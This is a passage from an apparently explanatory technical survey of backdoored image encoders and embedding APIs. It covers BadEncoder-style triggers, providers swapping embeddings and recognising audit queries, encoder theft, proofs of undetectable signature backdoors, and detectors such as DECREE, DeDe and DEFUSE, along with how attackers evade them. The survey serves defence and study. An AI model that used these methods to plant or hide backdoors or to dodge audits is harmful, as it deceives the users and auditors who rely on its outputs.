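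Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. Bagwe and colleagues write that the attack works without reducing accuracy even when the provider knows only the label it wants to produce, but accuracy on SST5 in that test was 40.70%, more than 11 points below the clean encoder's. The test of what each part of the method contributes is also hard to trust, because its two comparison rows repeat figures the paper gives elsewhere for the clean encoder and for a different attack.

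The provider in this study could also use a simpler attack, with a few lines of server code that look for "cf" and return a stored embedding, with no loss of accuracy on other texts. Bagwe and colleagues compare BadEmd only with attacks that change the encoder, so they don't show that a dishonest provider would need it. The more useful finding is that a provider can make up for the missing labels and classifier with about a hundred labels of its own. That probably holds for pictures of things people recognise easily, but is unlikely to hold for the hospital's biopsy results.

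### Copying an encoder and reselling it

Customers can also attack the service, and a customer who copies its encoder can become a malicious supplier. To copy it, the customer sends images to the API, saves the embeddings, and trains a new encoder to reproduce them from the same images.

Liu and colleagues found a way to copy an encoder with few queries. The encoders they targeted give similar embeddings to a picture and to a flipped or recoloured version of it. The attacker can therefore query the service once per picture and use the returned embedding as the training target for all the altered versions. In one test, the attack made 2,500 queries, and a traffic-sign classifier built on the copy reached 79.17% accuracy. Querying the altered versions as well took 252,500 queries and gave 79.11%. Training without altered versions gave 51.50%. Against Clarifai's paid service, 5,000 queries produced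 a copy that kept at least 95% of the original's accuracy on four tasks.

*SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) puts the cost of training one image encoder at $5,713.92 and the cost of copying it at $72.49. The paper proposes a watermark that would let the owner recognise a copy. The owner trains the encoder to return secret embeddings for a few chosen pictures, and a decoder turns these embeddings into a secret code. Copying usually destroys a watermark, so the method simulates copying during training to find a watermark that the copy will also learn.

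This watermark is technically a backdoor used for a legitimate purpose. It suggests that a malicious backdoor could also survive copying if designed to. An ordinary backdoor probably wouldn't, because the pictures the thief uses for copying don't contain the trigger. A thief who wants to distribute a backdoor would normally have to add one to the copy, which is easy enough because the thief has its weights.

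Altering the embeddings doesn't stop theft very well, and can hurt paying customers more than the thief. When Liu and colleagues kept only the ten largest numbers in each embedding, the customer's traffic-sign accuracy fell to 48.67%, but a classifier built on the stolen copy reached 63.44%. Ren and colleagues later showed that a thief can partly undo the alterations. They trained 128 encoders, applied common defences to them, and used the results to train one kind of network to recognise which defence a service uses and another to restore the original embedding. On MNIST, with a service that both rounded its embeddings and added noise, this raised the accuracy of the simplest kind of copy from 71.24% to 95.87%. The gains were smaller on harder pictures. On ImageNette, a small set of ordinary photographs, accuracy rose from 55.20% to 60.23%. Ren and colleagues attacked encoders they had trained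 themselves, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a commercial service.

These recognisers are little help to a customer worried about swapped embeddings. They detect systematic changes to the numbers, such as rounding, but a swapped embedding can be an unaltered output of the encoder for a different picture.

The thief can use the copy in several ways. Liu and colleagues point out that the thief could run a competing paid service. Cong and colleagues mention that the thief could resell the copy or publish a version with a backdoor. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that the thief can study a copied model offline and use it to prepare further attacks. One such attack is to compute adversarial examples on the copy and try them on products that use the original. This attack doesn't require anyone to adopt the thief's encoder.

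A malicious publisher could copy the encoder behind a paid API, add a backdoor with BadEncoder, and upload the result to a model hub as an open replacement for the service. If the owner sells the encoder only through the API, this copy, unlike a tampered copy of CLIP, would have no free original to compete with, and it could save users a lot of money. Each step costs little, but the experiments here test only the copying. The publisher would still have to persuade users that the copy is as good as the original, and the owner might find a watermark in it. Users who can get a strong encoder free from a well-known laboratory also have little reason to take a stranger's imitation of a commercial one.

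### Contracts, identities and records

An embedding service usually has a contract with its customers, unlike an anonymous account on a model hub. A contract may deter a company that has assets to lose, but only if customers can prove that the company broke the terms. The terms may also leave the provider plenty of freedom. Google's, for example, let it discontinue any API at any time without liability. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of language model services, found that providers announce model changes in changelogs and on deprecation pages, but not in the model's responses. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites evidence that commercial machine-learning services often change without explicit notice to users. A customer who finds that an embedding has changed therefore can't assume that the provider is dishonest.

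A known identity probably restrains a large company more, since it would risk its whole business for one wrong label. But the company that bills the customer may not run the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes resellers of language models, two of them run by individuals. One reseller combined more than 54 upstream providers and labelled the origins of some as undisclosed. Another belonged to a laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university and listed some models as coming from unknown sources. If embedding services have similar resellers, customers may not know who computes their vectors.

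Customers can also record the embeddings they receive and compare them with later ones. This should work better than recording a chatbot's answers, because an unchanged encoder returns almost the same numbers each time it receives the same picture. However, resending a picture from the same account would not expose a consistent swap, since the service can return the same wrong embedding again. Two customers who compare embeddings of the same picture are more likely to detect a swap, but only if the service targets that picture and swaps the embedding for just one of them.

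Research on language models suggests how a service might avoid being caught. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a dishonest provider can recognise test queries and answer them honestly, or mix honest answers with substituted ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats a service that substitutes only a small share of its answers as the hard case for an auditor. An extreme example would be an embedding service that swaps the embedding of only a single stop sign. If the customer noticed, the provider could plausibly claim that a cache fault had returned the embedding of an earlier picture.

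Stronger checks need the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) surveys methods for proving that a service ran the promised model. It finds only one that a customer can use alone, a statistical comparison that requires a copy of the model's weights. If the weights are secret, the customer can only compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes a system in which the provider records intermediate results from the model's layers and gives the customer hashes (short fingerprints) of them. The customer can later choose part of the computation to check. A protected area of the provider's processor then repeats that part and compares the results. The test models included DINOv2. Recording added about 10% to the response time in the best configurations, and each check took 5 to 30 seconds.

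Such a system could detect a swapped embedding if the customer checked that request. It would not detect a backdoor that was in the encoder before the provider published its fingerprint, because the checks show only which weights produced the embedding, not whether those weights are safe. A dishonest provider that agreed to these checks would have to put its backdoor in the weights and could no longer change the attack from one request to the next.

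## Mathematical results on what inspection can prove

The obvious way to check an encoder for a backdoor is to try many pictures and look for wrong answers. A simple probability calculation gives the chance that this will reveal the backdoor.

### Testing with random pictures

Suppose an encoder misbehaves on a fraction p of pictures, and the user tests it on n pictures chosen independently at random. Each picture misses the bad behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one test picture meets it is therefore

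1 − (1 − p)^n

If an encoder gives a wrong output for 1 in 10,000 pictures, a user who tests 10,000 random pictures has about a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. The user needs to test about 30,000 pictures for a 95% chance and about 46,000 for a 99% chance.

A tester could encounter the behaviour without noticing it. A classifier with 95% accuracy already mislabels about 500 of 10,000 pictures, so one more wrong label would not stand out.

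If the trigger is a patch that never occurs naturally, p is zero for ordinary photographs, and testing any number of them will not reveal the backdoor. Random pixels are hardly better. BadEncoder's white square of 10 × 10 pixels covers 300 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so random pixels would form it about once in 10^722 images. The backdoor may also react to nearly white squares, but these would still be too rare to find by chance.

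Users can improve their odds of detecting a backdoor by pasting likely trigger patches into the test pictures. Then p is the share of their guesses that activate the backdoor. It could be quite high if the trigger is a white square, but is practically zero if it is an optimised noise pattern. Users with access to the weights can also use gradients to search for a trigger instead of guessing.

The formula assumes that the same function answers every query. If an API provider swaps embeddings for only one account, p is zero for every other customer's tests.

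### What hashes and reference images prove

With a good cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same hash. If a downloaded encoder's hash matches the original publisher's, the user can be confident that the files are identical. This rules out tampering by a republisher or anyone else after the publisher computed the hash.

A matching hash doesn't show that the original file was safe. A backdoor from a malicious publisher, an insider or poisoned training data would pass the check. The user also needs to get the hash from a separate, trusted place, because an intruder who replaces a file can often replace the hash displayed beside it. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering either, because converting an encoder for another software framework changes the file even if the weights stay the same. In that case, the user would have to compare the weights directly.

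An API customer has no file to hash, and a provider can quote the correct hash while running a different encoder. But the customer can save the embeddings of some reference images and compare them with new ones. A few images are enough, because switching encoders changes practically all embeddings. This comparison would probably also expose a switch to a BadEncoder-style copy. Such a copy keeps ordinary embeddings close to the originals, but probably not within the one part in a million seen between repeat runs of the same encoder. The customer would not learn why the model had changed.

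Unchanged reference embeddings are much weaker evidence. If the provider swaps the embeddings of one picture in 10,000, a set of 100 reference images has only a 1% chance of including an affected one. If it swaps only the embeddings of pictures with a certain sticker, or of another customer's pictures, the chance is zero. If the backdoor was already there when the customer saved the first embeddings, comparing later embeddings with them will show no change.

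### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases even a cleverer inspector could not do better. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier from an untrusted company. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have built in a secret way to get any loan approved, such as changing the last few digits of the requested amount, and could sell this service to applicants.

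Their definition compares an honest training algorithm, which produces a model h, with a dishonest one, which produces a model h′ and a secret key. The key lets its holder alter any input slightly so that h′ gives a different answer. An inspector A receives a model made by one of the two algorithms and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A, the difference

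|Pr[A outputs 1 on h] − Pr[A outputs 1 on h′]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that A's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. In practice, the inspector does hardly better than tossing a coin.

The definition of undetectability has two main versions, one for an inspector who can only query the model and one for an inspector who has its weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the second is the stronger guarantee, because someone who has the weights can run every query test and many others.

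Goldwasser and colleagues give three results:

| Inspector's access | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Any classifier, however trained | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Weight access | Random Fourier feature networks, with one hidden layer of random cosine units and a trained output layer | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers |
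| Weight access | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero | Sparse PCA is hard (finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables) |

The query-access result uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone can verify. The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the clean model's answer. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, an inspector would have to forge a signature. Comparing the two models doesn't help, because the inspector still can't find an input on which they differ. Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check, but still can't trigger the backdoor.

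This result carries over to an embedding API almost directly. The argument doesn't depend on the output being a label, and the provider can put the signature check in ordinary server code. The service would return the normal embedding unless a picture contained a valid signature. No practical number of queries would reveal the check unless the customer could break the signature scheme.

The results that assume access to the weights are more surprising, but they cover much simpler networks. In these results, the supplier follows the prescribed training procedure and data, and cheats only by replacing the random starting numbers with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. A proof that the supplier trained the model correctly would not rule out this tampering unless it also covered how the starting numbers were generated.

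The attacker triggers the cosine-network backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the pattern and use the backdoor too. A supplier would also gain little from planting it, because people without the key can efficiently compute adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

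These weight-access theorems also don't apply when someone republishes an altered encoder and the user has a trusted copy of the original. The inspector in the definition doesn't know which random numbers an honest supplier would have used, whereas this user can find the change by comparing the weights.

### Deeper networks

Large image encoders have many layers, and their makers train most or all of the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the 2022 weight-access proofs don't extend to them. The proofs assume that honest weights come from a known random distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. They also cover only a single layer, so they don't address how a hidden signal passes through later layers.

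Program obfuscation is one way around this. It rewrites a program so that reading it reveals almost nothing beyond what it computes. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that uses obfuscation to hide backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models from people who can inspect the weights. The construction is far too slow for practical use. It also requires honest suppliers to release obfuscated models, because otherwise obfuscation itself would look suspicious.

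Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem covers deep networks and is the closest of these results to an image encoder. It has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that reduces n input numbers to m and stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers never shrink or stretch distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The supplier chooses a secret pattern z and a first layer that almost cancels it. For any picture x, the embeddings of x and x + z are then nearly identical, even if z is scaled up enough to change the picture visibly. This is almost the reverse of BadEncoder, because a large change to the picture barely changes its embedding. If standard assumptions about lattice problems hold, someone without z can't efficiently find any pair of inputs whose embeddings are nearly as close.

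The hiding is statistical, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell the backdoored network from an honest one. The guarantee gets stronger as the first layer compresses more. On a scale from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (certain detection), an inspector's advantage is at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small embedding model for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. A linear classifier on its embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the theorem guarantees little at this size. The researchers leave a precise estimate to future work. In separate tests on random matrices with 100 inputs and 30 outputs, the planted pattern produced an output of size 3.3 × 10^−10,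 while three search algorithms found no output below 0.13. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover a pattern this strong. The researchers think it might still be hidden from any efficient test, but they haven't proved this.

Other work deals with models closer to ordinary ones but offers weaker guarantees. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives a result for pretrained image classifiers that relies on sparse PCA and hides the backdoor only from efficient inspectors. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to convolutional networks and transformers, the types used for most image encoders. It supports this with experiments against several defences but does not fully prove that the backdoor is undetectable to an inspector with access to the weights.

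### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods for doing this that need only query access and don't assume the supplier is honest. The methods do require the model to be accurate on most inputs, which the user can test, and the correct answers to follow a known kind of pattern.

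The easiest case is when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. Suppose the user wants an answer for x*, which the attacker may have chosen. The user picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, runs the model on them, and uses the line through the two outputs to estimate the answer at x*. The user repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates. Because the user never runs the model on x*, rigging its output there has no effect. The attacker could rig the outputs at the random points only by making the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, which the user would notice.

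Larger inputs don't require more queries, but they do require a more accurate model. To guarantee an answer within δ for n input numbers, the basic method needs the model to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the model would have to be about 61,000 times more accurate than the answer the user wants. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy when the noise in the correct answers is benign. They also give methods for polynomial functions and for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

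None of this yet works for image encoders. Whether a picture shows a stop sign is not a linear function of its pixels, and the method's random points would mostly look like noise. The user's classifier is often linear in the embedding, but this doesn't help because the supplier controls the embedding. Anyone designing a secure method must assume something about the data, because no such method can work for every distribution.

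In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues had proposed a simpler defence for models with outputs between −1 and 1. The user adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged outputs for two inputs x and y differ by at most

(e√2 / σ) × (distance between x and y)

Averaging over nearby inputs works only if the trigger is a small change. BadEncoder's square, pasted over a black corner, changes 300 colour values by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a distance of about 17.3. To guarantee that the output moves by no more than half its range, σ would have to be about 67 times the difference between black and white, which would leave nothing of the picture. According to the 2024 paper, a malicious supplier can also make the model wrong on everything near a chosen input, so that the average is wrong too.

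Fine-tuning weakens many learned backdoors but may not affect a signature check. The check stays inactive on ordinary pictures, so training on them often gives no gradient to change it. The 2022 paper also shows that running three copies of any network and taking a majority vote produces a network that gradient descent can't alter. But a user who tried to fine-tune this network would soon notice that it wasn't learning.

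### What the theorems say about real encoders

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain backdoors in classifiers evade every efficient detector with the access to the model specified in their theorems. Their conclusion that detection is impossible applies only to these cases. The theorems don't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in CLIP or DINOv3, or that an attack like BadEncoder is equally hard to detect. BadEncoder has no proof of undetectability, and a later detector caught it.

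A signature backdoor would also be awkward to use on pictures. Many systems resize or compress a picture before embedding it, and a signature normally fails if a single bit changes. The 2022 paper notes that error-correcting codes can make the signature less fragile. Even so, getting a signature through a car's camera would be much harder than putting one in an uploaded file. An API provider has an advantage here too, because its server can check the uploaded file for the signature before resizing it.

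There is no mathematical description of the weights that honest training produces. An attacker therefore can't easily prove that a backdoor in a downloaded encoder is hidden, and a user whose tests find nothing can't prove that the encoder is clean.

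## Detection experiments with weights and with embeddings only

Most published attacks come without proof that they are undetectable, so a practical detector may still catch them. Some detectors check an encoder before the user adopts it, and others check individual pictures while the product runs. The important measures for both are the detection rate, which is the share of backdoored encoders or triggered pictures that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean ones that it flags.

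### Defences borrowed from classifiers

Jia and colleagues tried three existing defences against BadEncoder, and none worked well.

Neural Cleanse examines a finished classifier and searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign other pictures to that class. A class with a backdoor should need an unusually small patch, and the method flags the classifier if its "anomaly index" is above 2. The search needs some clean pictures and gradients through the whole classifier, including the encoder. Jia and colleagues gave it each task's test pictures and got indices of 1.94 for traffic signs, 1.34 for house numbers and 1.25 for STL10, so Neural Cleanse missed all three backdoors.

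Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) got more mixed results in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. Neural Cleanse detected their backdoor, which targeted house numbers, in a house-number classifier, with an anomaly index of 2.18. It missed the backdoor when they used the same encoder for traffic signs or STL10, because neither task contained the attacker's target class. A user with one of those tasks may be safe for now, but wouldn't learn that the encoder is compromised and might later reuse it for house numbers.

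To use MNTD, a defender builds many clean and backdoored models, records their outputs on a set of chosen pictures, and trains a detector to tell the two kinds apart. Jia and colleagues built 200 of each kind. On 20 downstream classifiers, half of them backdoored, the detectors were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. They then adapted the method to encoders, giving the defender 2% of the original training data, and accuracy was 52%. This second test covered only six encoders, and Jia and colleagues accept that more examples might help. But Feng and colleagues put the time to train one backdoored encoder at 48 hours, so the 2,048 backdoored examples in the largest version of MNTD would take about 11 years on one machine.

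PatchGuard tries to limit the influence of any small patch rather than detect a backdoor. It uses a network in which each internal feature depends on a small part of the picture, and it masks features with suspiciously strong effects. Against BadEncoder, it cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to between 46% and 60%. It is also meant to prove that no patch up to a given size could change a correct answer, but it could not prove this for any test picture. An API customer can't use PatchGuard, because the embedding has already mixed the features.

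### Searching the encoder for a trigger

Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, examines the encoder directly. It relies on a side effect of BadEncoder's training, which gives all triggered pictures nearly the same embedding. Feng and colleagues found that adding the trigger to 1,024 random pictures raised the average cosine similarity between their embeddings from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

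DECREE looks for the smallest trigger that causes such a collapse:

1. It starts with a random pattern t and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
2. It stamps the pattern on a batch of clean pictures, so that each picture x becomes (1 − m) · x + m · t.
3. It uses gradients to adjust t and m until the average cosine between the stamped pictures' embeddings exceeds 0.99, while keeping the mask as small as possible.
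4. It divides the size of the resulting trigger by the largest possible size, and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1.

The user doesn't need labels or knowledge of the attacker's trigger or target. The search normally used 1,000 pictures, which didn't have to come from the encoder's training data, but 50 gave nearly the same result in one test. The search took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders.

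Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders (99.1%) and 2 of the 111 clean ones (1.8%). The three it missed were CLIP encoders whose backdoor targeted a text caption instead of a picture. Captions can describe the same target in several ways, so the triggered embeddings were probably less concentrated.

These error rates may not carry over to a model hub. If one encoder in 1,000 on a hub had a backdoor, a scan with these rates would flag about 18 clean encoders for each backdoored one. All the false alarms came from small CIFAR-10 encoders. None of the 36 clean ImageNet and CLIP encoders caused one, but a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 8%. All the encoders tested were ResNets, an older type than the vision transformers in the DINOv3 family.

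The researchers also chose favourable targets, leaving out image-target backdoors with success rates below 99%. They designed DECREE for patches, and it missed CTRL, an attack that spreads a faint trigger across the whole picture, with a size ratio of about 0.23. It also missed SSLBackdoor, a data-poisoning attack, although that attack worked less than 10% of the time. DECREE caught BadEncoder in Liu and Zhang's vision-language experiments but missed their own attack, BadVision.

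An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to keep triggered embeddings further apart. Feng and colleagues tried this by adding a term to BadEncoder's loss, with a weight α that controls how strongly the term separates the embeddings. The table shows averages over ten encoders for each value of α.

| α | Classifier accuracy | Attack success rate | Trigger size ratio | DECREE's verdict at 0.1 |
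|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.22% | 99.73% | 0.056 | Backdoored |
| 0.5 | 72.95% | 93.60% | 0.084 | Backdoored |
| 1.0 | 72.48% | 69.90% | 0.140 | Clean |
| 2.0 | 72.08% | 31.00% | 0.276 | Clean |

Feng and colleagues conclude that it is hard to evade DECREE and keep a high success rate. But a 70% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try several pictures, and a weight between 0.5 and 1 might do better. The loss of about four points of accuracy could be a bigger problem for an attacker trying to attract users.

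DECREE needs gradients, so it suits people who have the weights. An API customer could in principle estimate the gradients from queries, as Fu and colleagues did. At their 200 queries per picture per step, a batch of 128 pictures would take more than 25,000 queries for each adjustment of the trigger. No one seems to have tested this on a commercial service.

### Checking each embedding against its picture

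DeDe, from Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, asks whether an embedding fits the picture it came from. If a triggered picture of a cat has the embedding of an aeroplane, an attempt to reconstruct the picture from the embedding should go wrong. The method has four steps:

1. The user sends ordinary pictures through the suspect encoder and stores the embeddings.
2. The user trains a decoder, a network that reconstructs each picture from its embedding and a few visible patches. In most tests the decoder sees about 10% of the picture.
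3. When a new picture arrives, the decoder reconstructs it with even fewer patches, about 1%, so that it has to rely on the embedding.
4. The user compares the reconstruction with the picture, pixel by pixel, and raises an alarm if the error is too large. The suggested threshold is 1.5 times the average error in training.

DeDe needs only the encoder's embeddings, without access to its weights or gradients. Hou and colleagues describe a user who downloads the encoder. They do not test an API, but the same procedure would work with one. In one example, they trained DeDe's decoder on 50,000 pictures in 71 minutes on a single graphics card. At the price Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai, 50,000 embeddings would cost about $160. The pictures can come from a public collection, and a small share of them can contain triggers.

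When half the test pictures carried a trigger, DeDe detected 93.1% of them for BadEncoder, with a false alarm rate of 6.9%. For DRUPE, a version of BadEncoder that hides triggered embeddings among ordinary ones, the rates were 97.6% and 2.4%. DeDe did worst against BadCLIP, whose trigger is faint noise, with 85.0% detection and 14.9% false alarms. In each case the two rates add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers set the threshold where misses and false alarms were equally common. A user who doesn't know which pictures have triggers couldn't find that threshold.

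False alarms are a much bigger problem when triggers are rare. In another test, 100 of 10,000 pictures carried BadEncoder's trigger. DeDe detected 92 of them but also flagged about 820 clean pictures, a false alarm rate of 8.3%. Only about one alarm in ten was real, and in a product under attack, probably far fewer than 1% of pictures would carry triggers. A hospital might accept having people check 8% of its pictures, but this would be a nuisance for a photo search engine.

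Hou and colleagues also tested DECREE and reported that it did worse than chance. This comparison is unfair because they scored DECREE on individual images, whereas it is designed to judge whole encoders. They note that it still recognised the BadEncoder and CLIP encoders as backdoored, but not the DRUPE ones.

### How the older detectors compare with those of 2026

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) keeps DeDe's basic idea but changes the reconstruction and the comparison. It adapts Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, to produce a picture from an embedding alone. A trusted encoder, DINOv2, then embeds both the original image and the reconstruction, and DEFUSE raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is below 0.1. Because the comparison uses embeddings rather than pixels, a reconstructed dog can face the other way, for example, as long as it is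 still recognisably a dog.

DEFUSE also needs only embeddings, but many more of them. The researchers adapted the generator using roughly a million pictures from 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They tested DEFUSE on a small ResNet and on CLIP, and retested DeDe on the same attacks. They published detection rates and precision (the share of alarms that are real). The false alarm rates in the last two columns are calculated from these, assuming that half the pictures carried triggers, as the scores of the near-random detectors suggest.

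| Attack | DeDe, original test: detected / false alarms | DeDe, 2026 retest: detected / false alarms | DEFUSE: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93% / 7% | 69% / 44% | 93% / 17% |
| DRUPE | 98% / 2% | 38% / 13% | 80% / 14% |
| CTRL | 87% / 13% | 96% / 94% | 76% / 23% |
| CLIP Backdoor (poisoned captions) | 100% / 0% | 85% / 69% | 98% / 8% |
| BadCLIP | 85% / 15% | 80% / 75% | 92% / 19% |

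DeDe was close to useless in much of the retest. Chen and colleagues blame the size of the pictures, 224 × 224 pixels, because decoders reconstruct larger pictures less well and comparing them pixel by pixel becomes unreliable. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues used pictures of the same size for CLIP and reported perfect detection of one attack. Details such as the decoder's training may also matter. A detector that works so differently for two research groups would be risky to rely on.

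The retest also included DBCL, a 2025 method that looks for unusual density among the embeddings. It found 92% of the triggered pictures from the CLIP Backdoor attack but was no better than chance on several other attacks.

DEFUSE does better overall, but it also works less well when triggers are rare. When 1% of the data carried triggers and the defender could discard at most 10%, it found 39.4% of BadEncoder's triggered pictures, and the attack still succeeded 87.9% of the time. Training an extra classifier with 10,000 clean pictures raised detection to 99.9%, but the user has to be sure that those pictures are clean. An attacker can also add noise designed to make the reconstruction look right. In a test on 50 pictures, this lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Masking the attacker's noise with random noise raised it to 0.90.

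*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) masks more and more of a picture and measures how its embedding changes. A clean picture's embedding changes gradually, while a triggered picture keeps the attacker's embedding until the mask disables the trigger, then jumps to a different one. The method requires no training, only several embeddings of each picture, so an API customer could try it. But a provider that swaps embeddings could easily defeat it by returning similar embeddings for all the masked copies.

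### Comparing the supplier with trusted encoders

A user who has other, trusted encoders can check more directly whether an embedding fits its picture. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, build on the observation that large encoders tend to give similar embeddings to the same pairs of pictures, even when different organisations trained them. Their method passes each picture through the suspect encoder and two trusted ones, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. The three embeddings are not directly comparable, so the researchers train a network to recognise which combinations come from the same picture. Its correct examples contain embeddings of one picture, and its incorrect examples combine the suspect encoder's embedding of one picture with the trusted encoders' embeddings of another.

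The network produces a score E, called an energy, which is low when the embeddings match. For an ideal network, the researchers prove that

average E for mismatched pictures − average E for matched pictures ≥ I

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the trusted embeddings reveal about the suspect one. The more the encoders have in common, the easier it is to spot a mismatch.

The incorrect examples are almost the same as the swapped embeddings that a dishonest API provider could return, so the method could work well against such a provider, although the researchers had backdoored encoders in mind. A provider might still evade it by returning the embedding of a similar picture. The proof concerns pictures paired at random, such as a dog and a lorry, which have less in common than a stop sign and a priority-road sign. To detect swaps between traffic signs, the customer would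 probably have to train the network on them.

This method, DeDe and DEFUSE also help API customers by checking the embeddings that the customers actually use, so a provider can't avoid detection by recognising test queries and answering those honestly. A customer can train the detector while the service's embeddings are clean and keep using the detector afterwards.

The weak point is the choice of trusted encoders. In one test with four of them, the attack still failed completely when the attacker had compromised any one except SigLIP2. It succeeded 25.7% of the time when SigLIP2 was compromised, and up to 78.2% of the time when SigLIP2 and one other were. A user with two good encoders also may not need the suspect one. It might be better at the task or already built into a product, but for many users the simplest defence would be to use DINOv2 instead.

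### Repairing the encoder or its output

The Platonic method can also repair embeddings. A second version of its network moves a suspicious embedding towards one that fits the trusted encoders. Across seven attacks on an image encoder, the repair cut the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy rose from 0.60% to 66.49% on triggered pictures, and was 77.47% on clean ones, slightly higher than without the defence. The repaired embedding contains information from DINOv2 and SigLIP2, so the higher accuracy on triggered pictures doesn't show that the original encoder's embedding still represented what was in them.

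DEFUSE can also regenerate the picture instead of the embedding, but this takes much more computation. For BadCLIP, attack success fell from 88.9% to zero, but accuracy rose only from zero to 28.4%, so the system stopped giving the attacker's answer but was still usually wrong.

Distillation repairs the encoder itself. The user trains a new encoder to imitate the suspect one on clean pictures, much as a thief copies an encoder through an API, and the backdoor probably doesn't carry over. Hou and colleagues mention one such method, which assumes that the encoder has a backdoor. The new encoder may lose about as much accuracy as Liu and colleagues' copy of CLIP, which kept at least 93% of the original's accuracy. An API customer could also use distillation to get a copy that the provider can't change, but the provider's terms probably forbid doing so.

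### Identifying the encoder behind a service

API customers may also want to know whether the service runs the encoder it advertises. Fu and colleagues' Pre-trained Encoder Inference attack addresses a similar problem, in which an attacker tries to identify the encoder inside a finished product. The attacker has a list of candidate encoders and can query each of them. For each candidate, the attacker builds images whose embeddings match that of a target picture, such as a photo of a dog, and sends them to the product. If the product treats only the images built for one candidate as dogs, it probably contains that candidate.

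A customer could use this test on a supplier that sells a finished classifier and claims it uses a particular encoder, such as CLIP. The test is less useful for an embedding API, because the customer can run the advertised encoder on the same picture and compare its embedding with the one the API returns. Both tests require the advertised encoder to be public.

Identifying the encoder is also not enough to show that it is safe. Images built for the original CLIP would probably also work on a copy backdoored with BadEncoder. Comparing embeddings directly is much more sensitive but can be hard to interpret, because an honest provider might resize pictures differently or store weights at lower precision to save money, and either would change the embeddings.

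Detecting a replaced model is harder with language-model APIs because a language model can give many different answers to the same question. Auditors therefore collect answers from both the service and a trusted copy, and test whether the two sets could come from the same model. An image encoder's embeddings of the same picture vary so little that one picture is often enough to detect that a provider has replaced the whole encoder.

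The difficulty described in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, that a provider can answer recognised tests honestly and substitute only some of the other answers, applies to embeddings too. Customers can avoid special test queries by rechecking a random share q of the embeddings they receive in normal use. If the provider swaps m embeddings, the chance of checking at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^m

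A customer who checks 5% of the embeddings has a 64% chance of catching a provider that swaps 20 of them, but only a 5% chance if the provider swaps one. Checking all of them would require running the encoder on every picture, and a customer who can do that doesn't need the API.

### A robustness certificate from the provider

Qu and colleagues designed REaaS to help API customers prove that small changes to a picture won't change its label. The customer can do half of this alone. For the linear classifier described earlier, suppose that class p wins with score s_p. The label can't change as long as the embedding moves by less than

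R = the smallest value of (s_p − s_k) / ‖w_p − w_k‖ over the other classes k

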